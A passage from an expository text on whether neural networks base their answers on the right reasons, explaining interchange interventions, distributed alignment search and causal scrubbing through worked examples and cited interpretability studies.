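One circuit follows the three-step procedure, comparing each pair and then comparing the two results. The other circuit also compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. A separate variable computes the whole answer at once from all four inputs, and the output copies that variable.

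On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the circuit's unused comparison has the value "differ" and the circuit answers no. If we replace that value with "match", the comparison's value on the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the circuit still answers no, because its output copies a variable that the swap didn't change. The same swap made the small network answer yes, and it would do the same to the straightforward circuit.

But we can also describe this circuit with different variables. We keep the comparison of the first pair and replace the whole answer with a new variable. This variable is "match" if the first comparison and the whole answer are both positive ("match" and yes) or both negative ("differ" and no), and "differ" otherwise. It always equals the comparison of the second pair, because the answer is yes exactly when the two comparisons agree. On 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, the first pair differs and the answer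 is no, so the new variable is "match", and the second pair does match. The new description loses no information, since the two comparisons together determine the whole answer. Described this way, the circuit has exactly the same structure as the straightforward one.

The same swap succeeds with the new variables. We set the first comparison to "match", leave the second at "match", and translate back into the original variables. Two matching pairs make the whole answer yes, so the translation puts yes into the variable that the output copies, and the circuit outputs yes. The unused comparison now seems to control the answer only because we changed the whole answer along with it.

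Geiger and colleagues describe this kind of intervention in general terms. Setting the first comparison in the new description replaces two rules of the original circuit. The comparison becomes a constant, and the answer, which depended on all four inputs, now depends only on the second pair.

They still accept that the circuit implements the three-step procedure in a minimal sense, because the new description allows perfect control over what the circuit does. They acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't really implement the procedure, and trace this to what we expect of a good explanation. If a child who does the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should do equally well with arrows in place of the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. Learning that she worked like the second circuit would not lead us to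 expect this.

The minimal sense is too weak for claims about basing. In the original variables, the comparison of the first pair makes no difference to the answer, so on McCain's account it can't be part of the answer's basis. The answer may still be well founded, because it depends on all four inputs in the right way, but it would be false to claim that the circuit reaches it by comparing the pairs.

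The difficulty is deciding which variables are the original ones. In a diagram we can stipulate them. In a trained network, the individual units are the obvious candidates, but networks tend to spread one piece of information over many units. Researchers who trained a network on the pairs task couldn't find the three-step procedure by looking at groups of units. They found it only after rotating the space of activations. So a researcher has to allow some re-description, but she also has to limit it, because otherwise almost any algorithm would fit almost any network that does the task.

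### Fifty networks and the colour of the ink

Wrong features and idle steps also occur in trained networks. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained 50 small image networks and examined each on 50 images. Every image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink. The first digit is a pointer. If it is below five, the network must judge the left of the other two digits, and otherwise the right one. The correct answer is yes if the chosen digit is at least five, which the researchers call "large".

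Each network has three parts that each turn one digit into a single bit, and a last part that computes the answer from those bits. In the intended algorithm, each bit records whether its digit is large. But in the images used to observe the networks, large digits were always red and small ones always green. A bit could therefore record whether its digit is large, whether it is red, whether it is both, or whether it is at least one of the two. Four possibilities for each of three digits make 64 algorithms, and observing more such images could not distinguish them.

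The researchers wrote down all 64 algorithms. They then chose interventions on which the remaining ones disagreed, such as recolouring a digit or replacing it with one of the other size, and discarded the algorithms that predicted the wrong answer. Six edits to an image were always enough to leave only algorithms that agreed about every edit of one or two variables.

The intended algorithm did very badly for some networks and very well for others:

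| Networks | Number | Wrong predictions by the intended algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ink always matched size in training | 5 | 52% |
| Ink matched size 99% of the time | 5 | 6% |
| Ink matched size 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 1% |
| Each bit trained on one of the four possibilities at random | 20 | 33% |
| Pointer's bit left unused | 10 | 52% |

The percentages cover interventions on an image that change at most two variables. The five networks in the first row had learned to use the ink, which is a wrong feature in the sense above. On images where ink matched size, they were 100% accurate, higher than the networks that had mostly learned to use size, because using the ink always gave the right answer. Anyone choosing a network by its accuracy on such images would have picked one that used the ink.

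The ten networks in the last row also had an idle step. The researchers trained the pointer's bit to encode the pointer's size, and it was correct for 99.0% of the digits whose ink didn't match their size. But the final part of the network received its information about the pointer through a separate route, which used the ink, and flipping the bit had no effect on the answer. Someone who read only the bit would have wrongly concluded that the network was using size.

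The pointer's bit affects the answer in all 64 algorithms, so none of them described these ten networks. The researchers still ran the same procedure on the networks, this time also allowing interventions on the bits. With up to two changes at a time, the surviving algorithms agreed with each other at the end of every run, but were always wrong about some intervention. In one run, flipping the pointer's bit had no effect, and the only explanation available among the 64 algorithms was a false one about the left digit.

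Twenty further interventions, chosen at random, exposed 93% of these mistakes. Targeted interventions are efficient because they test only where the rivals differ, but this means they can miss a mistake that all the rivals share. A researcher testing the case-file model should therefore run some random swaps as well. When the true algorithm was among the 64, the procedure's conclusions held in all 53,496 runs on networks with one bit per digit. Language models don't have such ready-made bits, so a researcher would first have to find the activations that play the same role.

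### When more than one algorithm fits

Even with a complete list of rivals, more than one hypothesis may pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The researchers tried two algorithms for the task, and both passed every interchange intervention. Together, the two algorithms fitted the network in 159 different ways.

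They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting the units in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 interpretations each.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

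These totals exaggerate the problem for basing. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A network that works out o4 in two places might just have a backup. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so there are few different swaps to try. The researchers accept that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

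One of their results suggests how to reduce the number of candidates. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, fewer explanations fitted, at least up to four gates. They had expected this because a network with more tasks has less spare capacity. The result is also a practical reason to follow Wedgwood and study the case-file model on other kinds of evidence, since an algorithm that fits door logs by luck may not fit the rest of the model's work.

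To support a claim about basing, the researcher has to rule out the deviant rivals, but she doesn't have to choose between sound algorithms. Suppose the case-file model passes every swap for "both records, or the camera" and also every swap for "the log or the camera, and the badge record or the camera". We couldn't say which intermediate result the answer rests on, but both algorithms get from the evidence to the answer by good reasoning. It would be much worse if the page counter, a deviant rival, passed as well.

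Li and colleagues also wanted to make that choice. They found activations in GPT-2-small that behaved almost exactly as o4 should, and concluded that the model uses the intended algorithm rather than the sound alternative. This is good evidence that o4 is a step in the model's reasoning. But two algorithms often fit one small network, so the conclusion would be stronger if a search for "o1 or o3" in the same model had failed.

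## Running interchange interventions

To test a hypothesis against its rivals, a researcher makes the same change in the algorithm, where she can work out the result on paper, and in the network, which she has to run. A Stanford AI Lab blog post illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result. On the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm's intermediate sum is 4 and its answer is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9. If we run the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 but set the intermediate sum to 9, it answers 14.

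We copy the activations that we think hold this sum from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 3, 5. If the network also outputs 14, that is evidence that these activations do hold the sum.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict the intermediate value from the activations, is an easier test, but it can't show whether the network uses that value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an addition network that has three units between input and output. One holds the sum of the first two numbers, one holds the third number, and one holds the total. The output copies the total and ignores the other two units.

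A probe can read the intermediate sum perfectly from the first unit. But if we replace the 4 in that unit with a 9, the network still outputs 9, where the algorithm predicts 14. So the network doesn't use the sum stored in that unit to compute its output.

The same paper found this gap in a trained network. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. One step in the researchers' algorithm was the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences. Probes could detect this relation at nearly every location examined, but swaps had the predicted effects at only a few.

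Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, adopt three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe tests only the first condition. A swap tests use by deliberately creating an error. When a researcher copies the activations for "both records show an entry" into a run on a file with no evidence, an answer of yes is wrong about the file but correct given the copied activations.

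### The condition for an exact fit

One successful swap is a single piece of evidence. For a complete fit, every swap has to succeed, and the name for this is constructive abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define it relative to an alignment, which must also include a rule for translating the values of each group of paired activations into values of its high-level variable. Write τ for the translation of the network's whole state and ω for the translation of an intervention. The algorithm H is a constructive abstraction of the network N if, for every intervention i that sets whole groups and has a translation,

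τ(N after i) = H after ω(i)

On the left, we intervene in the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then carry it out in the algorithm. The two results must be the same, meaning that the operations commute.

Each pattern of activations translates to the value that the algorithm's intermediate variable has on the input that produced the pattern, so the researcher doesn't have to invent the translation. If two inputs produce the same pattern but the algorithm gives the variable different values on them, the algorithm doesn't fit the network under that alignment. A pattern that no input produces has no translation, which is one reason to copy activations from a real run instead of making up numbers.

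Trained networks seldom fit perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For n pairs of a base b and a source s, it is

IIA = (1/n) × Σ [τ(N(b, Z ← s)) = H(b, X ← s)]

Here N(b, Z ← s) is the network's output on the base when the activations Z take the values they had on the source. H(b, X ← s) is the algorithm's output on the same base when the variable X paired with Z takes its value from the source. Each bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If every base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. The score therefore depends on the choice of pairs as well as on the network.

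### The four-input network by hand

The small network that compares two pairs of inputs shows how an exact fit works and where it stops. Call the inputs x1 to x4, and write ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The first-layer units for the first pair, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), add up to a = |x1 − x2|, and the two for the second pair add up to b = |x3 − x4|. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

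y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

The network answers yes ("same") if y is at most 0. The base input is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the source input is 1, 1, 0, 0. The two values within each pair differ in the base and match in the source, so the network should answer yes to both inputs.

| Run | First pair's units | Second pair's units | a | b | Value before the last ReLU | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
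| Base: 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | Yes |
| Source: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Base with the source's first pair | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | No |

The three-step procedure predicts this no. After the swap, its first check is "match" and its second is still "differ", so they disagree.

With inputs of 0 and 1, every such swap succeeds. Both a and b can only be 0 or 1, before and after a swap. The value before the last ReLU is 0 or −1.98 if they are equal and 0.01 if they are unequal. The 16 inputs give 256 ordered pairs for each check, and IIA is 100% across all of them. Geiger and colleagues do the same exhaustive check in *Causal Abstraction* for a larger version that compares shapes. Its 81 possible inputs give 6,561 swaps for each check and 531,441 that replace both checks at once, using two sources.

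If the inputs can be any real numbers, the fit is no longer exact. Subtracting 0.99(a + b) works for differences of unequal size only if the ratio between them isn't too large. On 3, 0, 1, 0, for example, |a − b| is 2 and the network subtracts 3.96, so it correctly answers yes. But when a is larger than b, the value before the last ReLU simplifies to 0.01a − 1.99b, which is positive if a is more than 199 times b. On 200, 0, 1, 0, that value is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01, so the network answers no, although both pairs differ. The same error occurs if b is more than 199 times a and a isn't zero.

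Swaps can reveal this fault even between inputs that the network gets right. The network correctly answers yes to (1, 0, 1, 0) and no to (200, 0, 0, 0). If we copy the first pair's units from the run on (200, 0, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 0, 1, 0), the procedure still predicts yes, because the first pair differs in both inputs. But the network answers no. The units encode the size of the difference as well as its presence, and a large enough difference affects the answer.

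Geiger and colleagues compare this network with a circuit that takes only 0s and 1s, so none of this contradicts their claim. But testing only 0s and 1s would give a perfect score without showing what happens at 200.

### The same procedure on a case file

For the case-file model, nobody knows in advance where o4 ("both records show an entry") might be. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect case files and keep those the model answers correctly.
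2. Choose a variable from the algorithm, here o4.
3. Choose a site, meaning a layer and a position in the text.
4. Pair the variable with all or part of the activations at that site.
5. Draw a base file and a source file, and work out what the algorithm answers for the base if o4 has its value from the source.
6. Run the model on the source and store the paired activations. Run it on the base, put the stored values in, and let the later layers compute the answer from them.
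7. Compare the answer with the prediction, then repeat with many other pairs.

Li and colleagues keep only correct answers so that they don't mistake the model's ordinary errors for failures of the hypothesis. This is reasonable, but it can discard evidence of deviant reasoning. A model that counts pages answers yes for a file that contains only two pages of irrelevant text. Because that answer is wrong, step 1 removes the file, which would have exposed the page counting. The researcher should look at the rejected files before setting them aside. If most of them are long files without evidence, she already has good reason to suspect that length affects the model's answers.

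The choice of site matters because every layer of a language model produces a separate list of activations for each token (a short piece of text). In GPT-2 and most chatbots, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that point. A site before the badge record therefore can't hold o4, which makes it a useful control. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used this kind of control on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights. They asked it to say yes only if a price was between two amounts, and also ran their search on the token just before the price.

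A site can also be too late in the model. If she copies everything at the last token of the last layer, the model gives the source file's answer. That would match the prediction for many pairs, but she would learn nothing about o4. *PLOT* (2026) addresses the problem of choosing a site. It matches variables to sites using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

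### Distributed alignment search

Step 4 would be easy if each variable had its own units. In the 2021 experiments, Geiger and colleagues swapped whole lists of activations at chosen tokens, trying one site after another. This method fails when several variables are spread over the same units.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the difficulty with a network that computes "and". We can use it for the two records, with 1 for an entry and 0 for none. The network has two units:

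h1 = 0.94 × log − 0.34 × badge

h2 = 0.34 × log + 0.94 × badge

The network answers yes if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8, which happens only when both records show an entry. Suppose the base file has only the badge record, the source file has both records, and we want to replace only the log's value in the base with its value from the source. The answer should then become yes.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Answer |
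|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: badge record only | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | No |
| Source: both records | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |
| Base with h1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | No |
| Base with the log's direction from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Yes |

Swapping h1 fails because each unit mixes the two records. If we treat h1 and h2 as the coordinates of a point, the network has rotated the log and the badge record by 20 degrees. Rotating the point back recovers exactly the log and the badge record as its coordinates. When we copy the log's coordinate from the source, rotate the result by 20 degrees again, and let the network continue, it now answers yes.

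In a trained network nobody knows the angle, and there may be thousands of dimensions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. If h_b and h_s are the activations at the site on the base and the source, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹(keep(R h_b) + copy(R h_s))

R is an orthogonal matrix, a change of coordinates that preserves lengths and right angles. After the rotation, "copy" applies to the coordinates paired with the variable and "keep" applies to all the others. R⁻¹ then turns the result back into ordinary activations.

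The rotation starts out arbitrary, so the first swaps mostly fail. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network, after the swap, gives to the answer the algorithm predicts. If the predicted answer is yes, a probability of 0.9 for yes gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation in small steps to reduce the total loss across pairs, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed.

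DAS found the rotation that revealed the three-step procedure in a trained network. In the network's first layer, Geiger and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% for the two checks with DAS, compared with 60% for the best groups of ordinary units found by brute-force search. They also tested a rival algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. DAS never got above 55% for that algorithm, with chance at about 50%, so it couldn't make these activations fit just any algorithm.

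A perfect score doesn't establish what the copied coordinates contain. The researchers also studied a BERT model that had learned to judge whether a sentence still holds after someone replaces one word, such as "taxi" with "car". Swaps for "the first word entails the second" reached an IIA of 100%. But when the researchers trained a second rotation inside the paired coordinates, they found a part that carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 98%. The coordinates stored the two words side by side rather than a conclusion about them. In the pairs network, the same search scored about 50%, so its coordinates held the result of the comparison instead of the objects compared.

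The case-file model might likewise store the two records side by side at the site that seems to hold o4. The researcher could check with a base that has only the badge record and a source that has only the log. If some part of the paired coordinates carries the log alone, copying that part should change the answer to yes, even though o4 is false in both files. The answer would still depend on both records, but the model would combine them after this site, and she would have to look for anything deviant in that later step.

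### Testing the rotation on new pairs

DAS trains the rotation to produce the answers that the algorithm predicts, so a high score on the training pairs is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm. The 2023 scores for the pairs network and the BERT model come from training pairs. Wu and colleagues tested the Alpaca rotation, which had 4,096 dimensions and 16.8 million adjustable numbers, on prompts that were not used to fit it.

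They trained one rotation on prompts that asked whether a price was between $5.49 and $8.49, then used it unchanged for the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The best site scored 94% on the old range and 95% on the new one. For an algorithm that checks both limits, the best score was 86% in the main experiment. It fell only to 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instructions and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

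They ran the same search on a language model with random weights, which couldn't do the task at all. Some rotations reached an IIA of 69%, about what always giving the most common answer would score. On the new prompts, all these scores fell to zero.

For the case-file model, the held-out files should differ from the training files in suspects, dates, wording and length. If the rotation picked out something specific to the training files, the swaps should fail on the held-out files.

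The original method also requires the researcher to decide how many coordinates to copy, and with 4,096 dimensions she can't try every number. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns this number together with the rotation. It places an adjustable boundary along the list of rotated coordinates. During training, coordinates near the boundary come partly from the base and partly from the source, so gradient descent can move the boundary. The boundary gradually sharpens until each coordinate comes entirely from one run or the other. In the successful Alpaca runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

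Researchers still use these methods. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how language models keep using the pronoun that a text has given someone. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a method that finds directions without an executable algorithm or a list of pairs with known answers, and describes DAS as the closest existing method. At its best layer, the new method matched or beat DAS in all but two comparisons on one benchmark, but it did worse than DAS in every comparison on another, RAVEL. The method could help with questions about basing, because a researcher who finds the directions without using her hypothesis can save all of the hypothesis's predictions for the test.

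### Choosing pairs that expose a deviant rival

Drawing base and source files at random can make a useless site look good. In the building example, the eight combinations of evidence give 64 ordered pairs, including each combination paired with itself. Swapping o4 should change the answer in only 12 of them, because the base must have no footage (otherwise the answer is yes regardless) and o4 must differ between the two files. The table shows how many swaps would match the intended algorithm's prediction, depending on what the copied activations carry.

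| What the copied activations carry | All 64 pairs | The 12 where the answer should change | The other 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both records show an entry" | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| Number of pages in the file | 40 | 9 | 31 |
| "The log or the camera shows an entry" | 44 | 4 | 40 |

A site with no effect scores 52 out of 64, or 81%. Geiger and colleagues addressed this in 2021 by focusing on "impactful" pairs, in which the algorithm predicts a different answer after the swap. A site with no effect scores zero on those pairs.

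Impactful pairs are less effective at exposing a wrong feature. The page counter passes 9 of the 12 because evidence that should change the answer usually also changes the length of the file. It does worse on pairs where the swap should not change the answer. For instance, if the base has footage and the source is empty, the intended algorithm still outputs yes after the swap, but the page counter outputs no. A researcher looking for deviance needs both kinds of pair and should report their scores separately.

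She can also choose pairs for which the rivals predict different answers. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that when each test gives a yes or a no, telling C rivals apart takes at least log₂ C tests in the worst case. The four possibilities in the table therefore need at least two tests, and the first two swaps in the earlier comparison are enough. The first swap is from a file with both records into an empty file, and the second is from a file with only footage into one with only the badge record. The answer changes only in the first swap if the activations carry o4, only in the second if they carry "the log or the camera", in both if they carry the number of pages, and in neither if the site is idle. In practice she would repeat both swaps with many files, since a single answer could be a fluke.

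The pairs also have to cover every route to the answer. When o4 is false, the correct answer is whatever the camera shows. Li and colleagues found activations in GPT-2-small that passed the test for representing the final answer on such inputs, but a feature that tracked only o3 would have passed too. If none of the researcher's files has both records, she could mistake activations that represent the camera footage for ones that represent the model's overall conclusion.

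The subtler page counter, which counts only the pages of the two records, passes all 64 swaps as long as a record with an entry always fills one page. A file in which the log alone runs to two pages would expose it, but the counter gets that file wrong, so step 1 would remove the file. She can keep the file by adding footage to it, which makes yes the correct answer. The file then passes step 1, and she can use it as the source for a swap into an empty file. If the copied activations carry o4, the answer stays no, and if they carry the number of pages in the records, it changes to yes.

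## Testing for other routes to the answer

Suppose the case-file model works out "both records show an entry" in two separate places, and answers yes if either place holds a yes or if there is footage. The researcher has found only one of these places. When she copies its activations from a file with both records into an empty file, the answer changes from no to yes, as it should under the algorithm. But when she copies them from an empty file into a file with both records and no footage, the answer should change to no and instead stays yes, because the other place still holds the original result. The swap changes the answer in only six of the 12 pairs where it should. She would miss all the failures if she tested only swaps that should change a no to a yes.

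A successful swap shows that a route can change the answer, but not that this route alone normally produces it. A second route might be a harmless duplicate, or it might count pages. To test for routes she hasn't thought of, a researcher can keep the parts she believes matter and replace everything else.

### How causal scrubbing works

Causal scrubbing systematically tests for other routes to the answer. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

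A hypothesis in their sense has three parts. The first is a graph of the network, in which nodes are computations and arrows show which computations feed into others. The second is a smaller graph of readable steps, such as the causal model of the building example. The third is a matching that pairs each step with its own node in the network. Every arrow between two steps must also exist between the paired nodes. The hypothesis implies that any network node without a partner is irrelevant to the behaviour.

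Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless. Activations paired with a step can come from any other file on which that step has the same value, and irrelevant activations can come from any file at all. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as it can in a single run:

1. Draw a reference file. Its correct answer is the one used for scoring.
2. Start at the output. For each step that feeds it according to the hypothesis, draw a new file on which that step has the same value as on the reference file.
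3. For everything else that feeds the output, use the activations from one file drawn at random.
4. Treat each new file from step 2 as the reference for its own step, and repeat the procedure until it reaches the inputs.
5. Compute the output from this mixture, score it, and average the scores over many reference files.

If one part of the network feeds two later parts, each route gets its own copy, and the copies can come from different files. Chan and colleagues prove that the procedure mixes the inputs as thoroughly as possible while still giving each step the combinations of values it would normally receive.

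The result is the share of loss recovered:

share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the unmodified network's loss, and the shuffled loss is its loss when its outputs are randomly reassigned to other inputs. A score of 100% means that scrubbing did not increase the loss on average, and 0% means that it increased the loss as much as shuffling did.

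### Scrubbing the building example

For example, a reference file might contain both records and no footage, so the correct answer is yes. The intended algorithm computes this answer from o4 (both records show an entry) and o3 (the camera shows the suspect). For o4, the procedure might draw a file with both records and footage, and for o3 an empty file. It then takes the two inputs to o4 from separate files, the log entry from a third and the badge entry from a fourth. Everything else, such as the length of the file, comes from files drawn at random. If the model follows the algorithm, it still answers yes.

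Now suppose the activations paired with o4 really hold the number of pages in the whole file, and the model outputs yes when there are two or more. If o4 is true, there are always at least two pages, so the answer is right. If o4 is false, the correct answer depends on the footage in the reference file, but the page count depends on the footage in a random one, so the model is wrong half the time. Since o4 is false for six of the eight combinations of evidence, the overall error rate is 37.5%. Shuffling the answers gives an error rate of 46.9%, so scrubbing recovers only 20%.

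The table applies the same calculation to four models, all of which are right about every combination of evidence before scrubbing.

| What the model does | Errors after scrubbing | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended algorithm | 0% | 100% |
| Counts the pages in the file | 37.5% | 20% |
| Works out o4 in a second, unlisted place as well | 9.4% | 80% |
| Uses the two records only if there is no footage | 6.3% | 87% |

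The researcher didn't need to write down any of the rivals to get these results, which is scrubbing's main advantage over choosing swaps by hand. She still needs varied files. The subtler page counter scores 100% unless the collection includes some two-page logs. If it does, scrubbing will sometimes draw one without the researcher having to pick it. If only one file has a particular value for a step, scrubbing can only replace that file with itself, which tests nothing.

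### Balanced brackets and repeated names

Chan and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The transformer was right on 99.99% of the test strings. Their earlier work suggested that it checked both whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and whether, reading from right to left, the opening brackets ever outnumbered the closing ones.

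They traced the checks to three attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information from one position in the text to another. The hypothesis that two heads carried the result of the first check and one carried the result of the second recovered 88% of the loss. This rose to 93% when they added that the first two heads also check whether the string begins with an opening bracket. More detailed hypotheses about how the heads got their information recovered less, with the most detailed recovering 72%.

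The step from 88% to 93% matters for questions about basing. Chan and colleagues point out that they could not have known from the first result alone that anything was missing. If a hypothesis names a feature that nearly always agrees with the one the network uses, scrubbing lowers the score only slightly.

The second experiment was on induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text has now reached "Durs", these heads help the model predict "ley". On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then attends to a position where the preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

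The researchers tested this on a small two-layer language model. Feeding its induction heads a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, so the scores below are shares of that 0.053 increase. An attention head takes three inputs: a query from the current position, keys from earlier positions that are matched against the query, and values, which the head copies. They scrubbed each input separately, then all three together.

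| Input scrubbed | Standard account | Refined account |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 51% | 97% |
| Key | 79% | 94% |
| Value | 90% | 97% |
| All three | 35% | 89% |

The refined account lets the query and keys depend on the last three tokens, and lets the induction heads use more of the first layer. The standard account therefore missed much of what this model did, although it would have seemed nearly complete to anyone who had tested only the values.

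### False hypotheses that pass

A hypothesis can score well because its errors cancel out. Chan and colleagues give an example with three influences on an output. In the case-file model, suppose the two records add 10 to the model's score for yes, another part subtracts 3, and a page counter adds 3. The total is 10, and a hypothesis that mentions only the records also gives 10, so it passes and the test doesn't reveal the page counter. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be rare, especially on the kind of data a model was trained on, because a part that only did harm would be unlikely to survive training.

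Scrubbing can even make a model look better than it is. In another of their examples, a model is asked for one digit of a scrambled number, but it can't work out the digit and can only guess. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points.

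Suppose the hypothesis is that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds, which is false. Scrubbing may then replace a hard round with any round whose output matches the hard round's correct answer. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that digit. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in hard rounds and about 2.6 overall, because the procedure chooses replacements using the correct answer, which the model doesn't know.

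Scrubbing also can't distinguish hypotheses that differ only inside a step. Suppose the hypothesis has a single step, "the answer is o5", paired with the whole model. The only permitted replacement exchanges outputs between files with the same correct answer, which changes nothing for an accurate model. The page counter scores 100% on this hypothesis. Adding o4 as a separate step exposes the page counter, but a hidden accident inside o4 would still go undetected, as it would with ordinary swaps.

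Chan and colleagues also allow a researcher to redraw the network's graph in any way that computes the same function, and they call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with the method. The circuit with the unused comparison shows why, since a change of variables made the comparison look as if it were used.

The choice of metric is another problem. The most detailed bracket hypothesis left a loss of 1.22, which counts as 72% recovered because shuffling gives a loss of 4.30. The shuffled loss is high because the model is confident, and confident wrong answers add a lot to the loss. Shuffled answers were right 61% of the time, which implies that about a quarter of the strings were balanced. A model that ignored the brackets and gave every string that same probability of being balanced would have a loss of just under 0.6, about half that of the scrubbed model.

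The researchers prefer to compare average loss rather than individual outputs because some of a model's behaviour is noise, which an explanation of its success needn't cover. That is reasonable for explaining why a model does well overall. But a claim about basing concerns why it gave a particular answer, so an investigator should also compare the original and scrubbed answers file by file. This would catch errors that cancel across files, but not the page counter above, which cancels within each file.

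### Letting an adversary choose the swaps

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary restrict the replacements. The adversary identifies something the hypothesis left out and requires the replacements to preserve it. If the score changes much, the hypothesis was incomplete.

In the example with the page counter, the adversary would ask to preserve the part that subtracts 3. The predicted score for yes then falls from 10 to 7, but the model's real score is 10. The researcher has to find the page counter to explain the difference of 3.

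Something similar happened in the bracket experiment, where a hypothesis about the second check recovered 77%. The researchers made the hypothesis more specific by splitting one set of activations into several terms and drawing each from a different string. The score rose to 81% and then 84%, even though a more specific hypothesis should be harder to satisfy. They concluded that drawing the terms separately had diluted a signal the hypothesis didn't mention, and rejected the higher scores. An adversary could bring the score back to 77% by requiring all the terms to come from the same string, which the more specific hypothesis also allows.

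The remedy is incomplete because the researchers don't know what to do when the adversary wants to redraw the network's graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. They also suspect that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. But an investigator can still use the idea informally by asking a colleague who doubts the hypothesis to choose what the swaps should preserve.

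### What scrubbing and swapping each rule out

Scrubbing replaces activations only in ways that, according to the hypothesis, leave every step's value unchanged, so it never checks what happens when a step changes. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every file matters, no replacements are allowed, and the hypothesis always scores 100%.

This makes scrubbing poor at detecting idle steps. Suppose the model stores o4 in two places but uses only one of them. If the researcher lists both, scrubbing gives each the right value and the answer stays the same, so the idle copy is wrongly accepted as part of the reasoning. An interchange intervention on that copy alone would have no effect, which would show that it is idle. If she lists only the idle copy, scrubbing randomizes the working one and the score falls.

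Interchange interventions are weaker than scrubbing at detecting other routes to the answer, because they leave everything outside the chosen activations as it was in the base file. For example, if the model recognizes footage by the length of the camera report, swaps of o4 will never separate the footage from that length. Scrubbing does separate them, by taking the footage from one file and the length from another. The researcher could also do this with swaps, but only if she thought to test the length.

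McCain requires that the reasons suffice for the belief when all its other direct causes are set to zero. Scrubbing comes closer to this than interchange interventions do, because it also replaces the causes nobody has listed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that setting a cause to zero only means stipulating that it is not a cause, so scrubbing doesn't have to set activations to the number zero. Activations from a random file come close to meeting the condition, because they still look normal but no longer depend on the file in question.

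McCain's condition is about a single belief, while the usual scrubbing score is an average over many inputs. To test a single answer, the person running the test can keep the reference file fixed and repeat the random draws. If the model still outputs "yes" almost every time, the listed evidence was enough for that answer.

### When log, badge and camera all say yes

If all three pieces of evidence place the suspect inside, the answer stays yes when any one of them is removed, and also when both records are removed. No single piece seems to make a difference, even though the answer must depend on something.

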